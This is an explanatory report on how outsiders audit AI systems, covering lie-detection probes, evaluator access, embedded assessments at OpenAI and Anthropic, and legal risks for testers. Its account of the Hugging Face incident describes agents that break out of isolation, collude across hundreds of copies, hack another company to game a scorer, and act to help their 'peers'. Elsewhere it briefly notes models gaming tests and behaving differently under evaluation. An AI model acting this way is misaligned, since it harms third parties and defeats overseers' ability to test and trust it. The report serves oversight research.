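In another task, the probe had to detect responses that a developer had falsified. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar case with the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

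With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries it made, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the case it belongs to. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe could see the number behind each answer, by another 0.06 when it could also see activations from the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with those from the layer nearest the input. A determined developer might falsify the activations too, but keeping many layers consistent would be harder than changing a one-word answer.

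The lie-detection task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, and a system prompt told it either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe:

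| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Without internal access, 3,000 transcripts gave an average score of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. An evaluator with only a chat window, who cannot see token probabilities, would get 0.86. The results differed between models. For Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts without internal access scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one layer.

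Even a detector that scores 0.98 can raise far more false alarms than it catches lies when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 10 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would catch 9 and raise about 500 false alarms.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as a model's denial that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When two of the models lied by choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the probe did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts tended to make a probe with internal access slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. The likely reason is that the text the model was processing included the instruction to deceive, so its activations may have reflected the instruction as well as the lie. An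 auditor could not rely on signs of such an instruction when looking for deception that nobody ordered.

The classifiers in the other two tasks had fewer than 900 parameters each and worked on artificial data, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Queries should still matter most for measuring a fairness gap, because the reason depends on what the auditor is measuring rather than on the size of the model. An auditor measuring a fairness gap would do better to negotiate for a higher query limit than for access to the weights.

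### Access for tests of dangerous capabilities

Evaluators who test whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack need to know the most the model can do, but a product's safeguards are there to prevent users from finding out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the access such tests require in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wanted to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't specify.

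One framework divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time. Its lowest level is black-box but gives evaluators far more than a customer gets. They can use versions of the model without safety training, switch off the filters and read the model's written reasoning. They also receive the system prompt and a list of safeguards, and have at least 20 business days. The middle level adds token probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data and details of the company's internal tests. The highest adds full white-box access, complete internal reports and more time.

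As of January 2026, evaluators often got less than even the lowest level of access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

They doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. A backdoor would remain very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator had the entire training dataset. But they suggest that token probabilities could partly make up for a short deadline, because the probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer replies. That fits the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. An evaluator can trade one resource for another when both reduce the same random error, but not when the evidence is only in something the evaluator can't access.

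Companies have real reasons to be careful about access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a filter would be useful to criminals. A small advocacy group could rarely protect such sensitive material, and seldom needs it to answer its own questions. Casper and colleagues propose software that runs an evaluator's analysis on the company's servers without releasing the weights. Evaluators could also work on site, on terms they agree with the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

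### What ordinary user access can settle

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But they reflect only the system the auditor queried. Kirgis and colleagues tested two API models that OpenAI's documentation presented as a way to evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour, and found that the models behaved differently from the chat window in conversations about delusions.

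A consumer group that compares products can pick the wrong winner if it tests them through the API instead of the chat window that customers use. Wang and colleagues ranked seven systems both ways and found that the rankings only partly matched, with an average correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean an identical order). On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost in the chat window, by 90.8% to 93.9%. The API and the chat window may have used different versions of a model, which matters to an engineer looking for the cause, but customers get the chat window's answers either way.

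Whether an evaluator of health advice needs to test the app itself, rather than the API, depends on what they are measuring. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the matching API models, three times each. With GPT-5.3, 98% of the app's answers invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 67% in the app and 99% through the API. The medical content varied much less. The conditions, tests and referrals in the answers differed only slightly more between the app and the API than between repeated answers from the same one.

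An API test may be good enough to check whether a chatbot mentions the right diagnosis, but not whether the app encourages a worried person to keep talking. Some features, such as ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, exist only in the app. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of health chatbots give researchers automated access to the consumer version.

Testing through the app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or triggering their bot defences. At that rate, 3,000 replies would take 60 hours. Terms of service may also forbid automation, and researchers' legal rights to company data vary. But using ordinary accounts offers some protection against falsified answers, because a company cannot easily treat testers differently if it cannot tell them apart from customers.

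User access provides little evidence about what happens out of users' sight. The tenants' union can show that 80 of 1,000 answers were wrong, but it cannot infer from them that the company trained the chatbot on landlords' guidance. A customer login does not reveal what a company's staff do with a more capable, unreleased model. A thousand harmless replies cannot rule out a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger. To make such claims, a group needs documents, a witness or an evaluator with deeper access.

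Civil society groups can sometimes get white-box access without asking for it, because some developers publish their models' weights. All four language models in the lie-detection task had published weights. Goyal and colleagues recorded the activations for about 20,800 transcripts in 2.4 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips, which a group could rent. The group would still need someone who knew what to look for in the activations. Published weights do not come with the training data, and a company that builds a product on an open model may add its own instructions and filters, so the group would have to test the finished product as well.

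## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with some of the access its employees have. GovAI notes in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested models before release and through external interfaces. But many risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally. An embedded evaluator can read records of what a model did during training, question engineers, and ask for more data when something looks odd, and the company can still keep confidential information on its own machines.

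A nonprofit working inside a company depends on that company for its evidence. The company decides whom to admit, what they may see and, in part, what they may publish. A nonprofit that offends the company may not be let back in, whereas a consumer group testing a chatbot from outside can open another account.

### Three researchers and six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days there over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their findings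 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These transcripts showed, as testing ChatGPT could not have, that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

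OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance. The investigators were to find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the required method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

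The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. It had already said publicly that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. METR's account is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would probably ask first.

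The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check the larger set, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider can use this kind of check to catch gaps in the data a company provides, but not to find a set of records the company never mentions.

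The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

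METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

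METR also disclosed a pressure that a redaction notice would not have revealed. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. This is a mild case of capture, in which an evaluator's choices bend toward the interests of those it examines or depends on. The motive was partly public-spirited, since METR wanted outsiders to investigate future incidents too, but readers still can't know what a less diplomatic draft would have contained.

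### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic used METR as a reviewer before it let a team into the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, much more than the company had offered before. The company said that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work and that evaluators could examine it on the public's behalf. The team has six members, with company computers and a place to work. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access to internal tools is nearly equal to that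 of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

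On the same day, METR openly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluation report says and whether it is published. Anthropic gave up control of the verdict but kept considerable control over the evidence. Readers of METR's assessment know who did the work and on what terms, but they have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. When a hobbyist posts every transcript under a pseudonym, readers can check the transcripts but don't know who produced them.

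Anthropic redacted nothing when it held a veto and a great deal after giving the veto up, probably because the earlier reviewers had seen only a written report and had few secrets to reveal. Deeper access gives an evaluator more findings, but also more that the company will want to withhold. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

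Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is a business. Apollo Research's status is less clear because it has operated as a nonprofit but also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

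Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed public terms for placing independent evaluators inside an AI company. Transluce staff will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027.

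Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine the controls that developers place on them or on their successors. According to OpenAI's description of METR's new work there, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and will choose its own priorities within that run. The two organizations have only preliminarily agreed on a later test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns.

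| Assessment | Team and time | Access | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July and August | Three people for six days | Transcripts and reasoning, but no use of the main model | Seven questions about one incident | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | First, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information but not veto conclusions |
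| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, and staff remarks need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

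The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one such model, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an unreleased one, it could tell the company and its oversight committee but not the public.

METR and Apollo also differ in how they can talk to staff. In August, METR's investigators asked to speak to the researchers on the case and talked to nine of them in some depth. Apollo has a list of employees OpenAI approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees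 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a case for requiring confirmation, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem would have to raise it with the evaluators while the company watched. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

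Transluce's list of terms does not restrict OpenAI's power to end the pilot early. At Anthropic, METR's access rests on a commitment the company made unilaterally. Either company would attract bad publicity if it ended its evaluators' access, but the evaluators have no evident way to prevent it from doing so.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both appeared willing to give evaluators wide freedom to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". OpenAI also published seven principles for assessors, one of which would give the company time to fix problems before findings came out, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

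The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

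AI companies can reasonably fear that an independent evaluator will take their secrets to a rival. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models faster could be very valuable to a competitor, and only a few companies could hire that evaluator next. Secrecy may even improve safety, because publishing how Anthropic speeds up its research could help others do the same.

Information that the companies regard as crucial intellectual property is often what an evaluator needs to judge risk, another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, how much AI speeds up a company's research is both a commercial secret and a measure of how soon its models might become dangerous.

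Evaluators and their supporters have answered that companies may protect secrets, but only within narrow limits. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The right that Anthropic and OpenAI secured over METR's reports covers any non-public information, which could include an internal test result that is merely embarrassing. Apollo's terms are better in this respect, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

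Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, makes a scientific argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which gives personal views and not METR's. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to game such tests. On this view, talk of "auditing" is premature because no agreed standard exists, and other researchers have to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write one. A financial auditor can keep the client's books confidential because readers know what an audit involves, but readers of METR's conclusions about Anthropic have no comparable rules to rely on.

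One remedy would be to let someone outside the company's management read both versions of a report and judge whether each redaction protects a secret or hides a failure. Transluce's agreement partly provides for this. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the foundation connected with the company being evaluated.

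### The evaluators' five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum letter contains five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
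3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. Companies may not retaliate over unwelcome findings, whether by suing or by cutting off the evaluator's funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

METR and Transluce are reasonably independent. METR took no fee for the August investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI supplied or will supply the computing power. They lack full editorial control because the companies can remove evidence. Goodfire is less independent. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Mowshowitz thinks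 its role looks much like contract work. An organization that works mainly for the developer's own researchers is closer to a second-party evaluator than to an outside check.

Both companies have brought in several evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm that is paid for the work, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR publicly disagreed with its host about the early-warning threshold, which is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can contradict its host in print.

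The strongest feature of these arrangements is the disclosure of their terms. Readers know about the approved list, the redactions and the ban on results for internal models largely because the evaluators insisted on publishing them. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation. METR and SecureBio have also begun to adopt it. The signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of terms that should be standardized and enforced. For now, an evaluator can use it to show readers where an arrangement falls short, but doing so does not oblige the company to offer more.

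Transluce's published terms offer no protection against retaliation. Anthropic's arrangement comes close to meeting the access condition, and OpenAI's pilots clearly do not. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in September, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it in several respects. Accepting them was probably sensible, since Transluce would otherwise have seen none of OpenAI's internal tests, but it shows how little an evaluator can do to enforce its own minimum conditions when the company controls access.

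GovAI's researchers recommend that embedded assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A pilot of six weeks or four months can't meet that standard, and the company would know in advance when the evaluators would arrive and leave.

### Whether METR can check a company

Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, and compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison a month before METR's team began working inside Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

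METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, some METR staff might have to stand aside.

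Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who can judge a frontier model often trained or worked alongside those who build one. But friendship can lead evaluators to soften a report unintentionally, and METR has acknowledged weighing its relationships with companies when it drafted the August report. Its later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it can still criticize a company despite such ties, but the disagreement was mild. METR has not yet faced the harder case of telling a friendly company that a model is too dangerous to keep running.

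The August investigation supports Gyges on staffing. Three investigators had to rely on an AI model they could not fully trust, and they expected it had made errors they had not caught. Six people at Anthropic can examine one subject closely but can't follow everything the company trains and uses.

The strongest complaint is that METR lacks authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can impose penalties, whereas METR's only power is to publish what Anthropic does not redact. Gyges also writes that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade real oversight, but the weak terms are poor evidence of that motive, since a company that sincerely wanted advice might offer the same ones. Still, legislators could mistake METR for a regulator whatever Anthropic intended. The forum's signatories and Transluce both warn that embedded evaluation cannot replace other kinds of oversight.

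Apollo Research defends embedding by pointing to what evaluators miss without it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, comes too late:

1. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.
2. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.
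3. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

The Hugging Face attack is a good example of the first problem. OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype, so no pre-release test would have included it. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, but the example is valid regardless. The third reason is weaker support for embedding, because a model can also recognize a test that embedded staff run. However, embedded staff have the advantage that they can read records of the model's ordinary work.

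Gyges and Apollo disagree less than they appear to. Apollo's argument shows that an evaluator needs inside access to find certain dangers, and Gyges's shows that an evaluator can find a danger without being able to stop it. METR currently has some ability to find such dangers but no power to stop them. If Anthropic ignored a warning, METR's main recourse would be to publish it and hope that employees, customers or legislators acted.

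More access would not close that gap or make the findings easier for others to confirm. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Only people Anthropic admits can repeat METR's work there, whereas anyone with a few test accounts can rerun a consumer group's prompts. A company that wanted independent confirmation could give a second organization the same records without showing it METR's conclusions, and let both publish any differences in their findings.

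## Legal protection and retaliation

Unlike an evaluator inside an AI company, who has a contract even if its terms are poor, a group that tests a chatbot uninvited has to rely on the general law. It needs permission to test, because the company's terms or a computer-misuse law may forbid the tests. If the evidence is in the company's records, it also needs a right to that data. After publishing, it needs protection from retaliation for its findings.

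An evaluator may be free to test an AI system without having a right to its data or protection from lawsuits over published findings. A tenants' union may be free to put 1,000 questions to a chatbot but have no right to see its logs, and a researcher with a legal right to a platform's data can still be sued over the resulting paper.

### Rules that can forbid a test

People who open an account usually accept terms of service, which form a contract. These terms commonly ban automated use, attempts to defeat safeguards and false registration details. Where false details are banned, an adult who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the contract by registering, even without entering a prompt.

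The company's simplest response is to close the evaluator's account, which it can do without going to court. The evaluator can then lose the account's history as well as access. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, could not quickly have replaced the long-used ChatGPT accounts that produced its parental alerts.

Breaking computer-misuse law carries heavier penalties than breaking a company's terms of service. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the act, holding that people do not violate it by using information they are entitled to see for a forbidden purpose. Someone who only breaks a chatbot's terms is therefore unlikely to be committing a crime. The law is less clear about testers who open a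 new account after a ban.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for such researchers, told the 2024 workshop summarized by Stanford HAI that the law also needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Getting a chatbot to recommend a starvation diet, for example, may not count as security research, whereas tricking it into revealing a stranger's password clearly does.

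Copyright law can also deter testers, because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI systems, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024. The Office attributed their difficulties mainly to companies' terms and account controls, which an exemption would not have changed.

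The tests that these rules prevent are hard to count, since a study that a university's lawyers stop is never published. Geiger said that real examples of abandoned research would help the argument for legal protection.

### Promises not to sue or ban

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to anyone who tests their products in good faith and follows their rules for disclosing flaws. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue these testers, and the technical safe harbor is a promise not to close their accounts.

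A criminal who wants weapons instructions and a researcher who wants to know whether the chatbot provides them may type the same prompts, which makes them hard to tell apart. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose that someone other than the company help decide who counts as a researcher. For example, a university might vet testers in advance, or an independent reviewer might hear appeals against bans.

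Several large developers already had safe harbors for security research when the proposal appeared, but Anthropic and Meta kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This makes the protection least reliable after an embarrassing finding, when a tester most needs it.

HackerOne, which runs programmes through which firms reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorized, agrees not to sue, and exempts testers from conflicting terms of service. A company can offer these protections only for systems it controls, so people testing a chatbot that one company built on another's model might need promises from both.

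Even a generous safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, not prosecutors or governments. A promise about testing also may not cover what the tester later publishes. Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems, told the workshop that auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

### Rights to data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a right to data from "very large" online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large.

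*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) describes the conditions under which vetted researchers can request data that the public cannot see. Applicants must belong to a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research or education. They must be independent of commercial interests, show that the project needs the data, and publish their results free of charge. Approval covers only one project, which must concern systemic risks, such as dangers to elections or to children. A research nonprofit can qualify, but a campaign group that also does some research probably can't.

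Nonprofits can get public data more easily. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act covers their researchers even if the organization's main purpose is not research, provided that they disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks. They can use this access to collect thousands of public posts, but not to obtain private conversations or a platform's internal tests.

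Detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on October 29, 2025. That December, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Among other things, it objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages.

Whether Article 40 applies to a chatbot depends on what the Commission designates. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties begin only once the Commission designates the service. If it designated search alone, a researcher might get data on how ChatGPT picks news sources but not on how it answers a suicidal teenager. Article 40 applies more easily to Grok where it is part of X, because X must assess the risks of its own features.

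The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, and Hartmann and colleagues consider this a serious gap. Providers of high-risk AI systems must show that their systems meet legal standards. For most stand-alone systems, such as software that decides who gets a welfare benefit, providers carry out the assessment themselves, because legislators assumed that suppliers were best placed to evaluate such complex systems. When the Act requires an outside assessor, that body gets full access to the training and test data and may examine the model. Researchers and civil society groups have no comparable access, so a welfare-rights group that suspects discrimination may have only its clients' rejection letters to work from.

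Hartmann and colleagues argue that companies assess their systems for compliance, while outsiders look for harm to the people they represent. They cite outside work that exposed bias in a Rotterdam system for detecting welfare fraud. They want amendments to give researchers and civil society access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. Their examples show that outsiders can find problems an official process missed, but not how often they would. Welfare data is also highly sensitive, and many small groups could not store it safely. Article 40 partly addresses this risk, because regulators already check vetted researchers' data security before approving a request.

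### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech and misinformation. According to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses lawsuit by X against nonprofit anti-hate speech organization* (2024), X alleged that the group had scraped data in breach of its terms and run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, alleging that CCDH had used another nonprofit's login for a tool that analyses posts. X sought compensation for millions of dollars in lost advertising.

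X did not sue CCDH for defamation. Under US law, a company with X's public profile would have had to show that CCDH published something false, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. With a contract claim, X could try to recover the same losses even if every statement was true. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight Institute at Columbia University and other groups urged the appeal court not to enforce a ban on scraping to recover such losses.

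Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 under California's law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. Such laws let courts quickly dismiss weak claims that target speech on a public issue. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), which supported CCDH, reports that the court treated the group's newsgathering, as well as its writing, as protected activity. This matters to evaluators because a law that protected only the finished report would leave them open to lawsuits over their testing.

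On appeal, X argues that its claims concern "data security" rather than speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. Companies have good reasons to limit scraping, including users' privacy, and a researcher's good intentions don't keep the collected data safe. But X's lost advertising is hard to attribute to the scraping, because advertisers would have had no reason to leave if CCDH had collected the same posts and published nothing.

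The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on September 30, 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits X had sued could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the decision as pending. CCDH won in the lower court after eight months, but it has now been defending the case for more than three years.

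Winning in California would not protect an evaluator from lawsuits elsewhere. X is also suing Media Matters, another American watchdog, in Ireland over an article that X considers defamatory. A Californian judge had blocked the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object to the location (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A group that publishes online may therefore have to consider the law of every country where a company could plausibly sue it.

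### Visa bans and deportation

In December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. They included CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed; Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. The department accused the five of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions.

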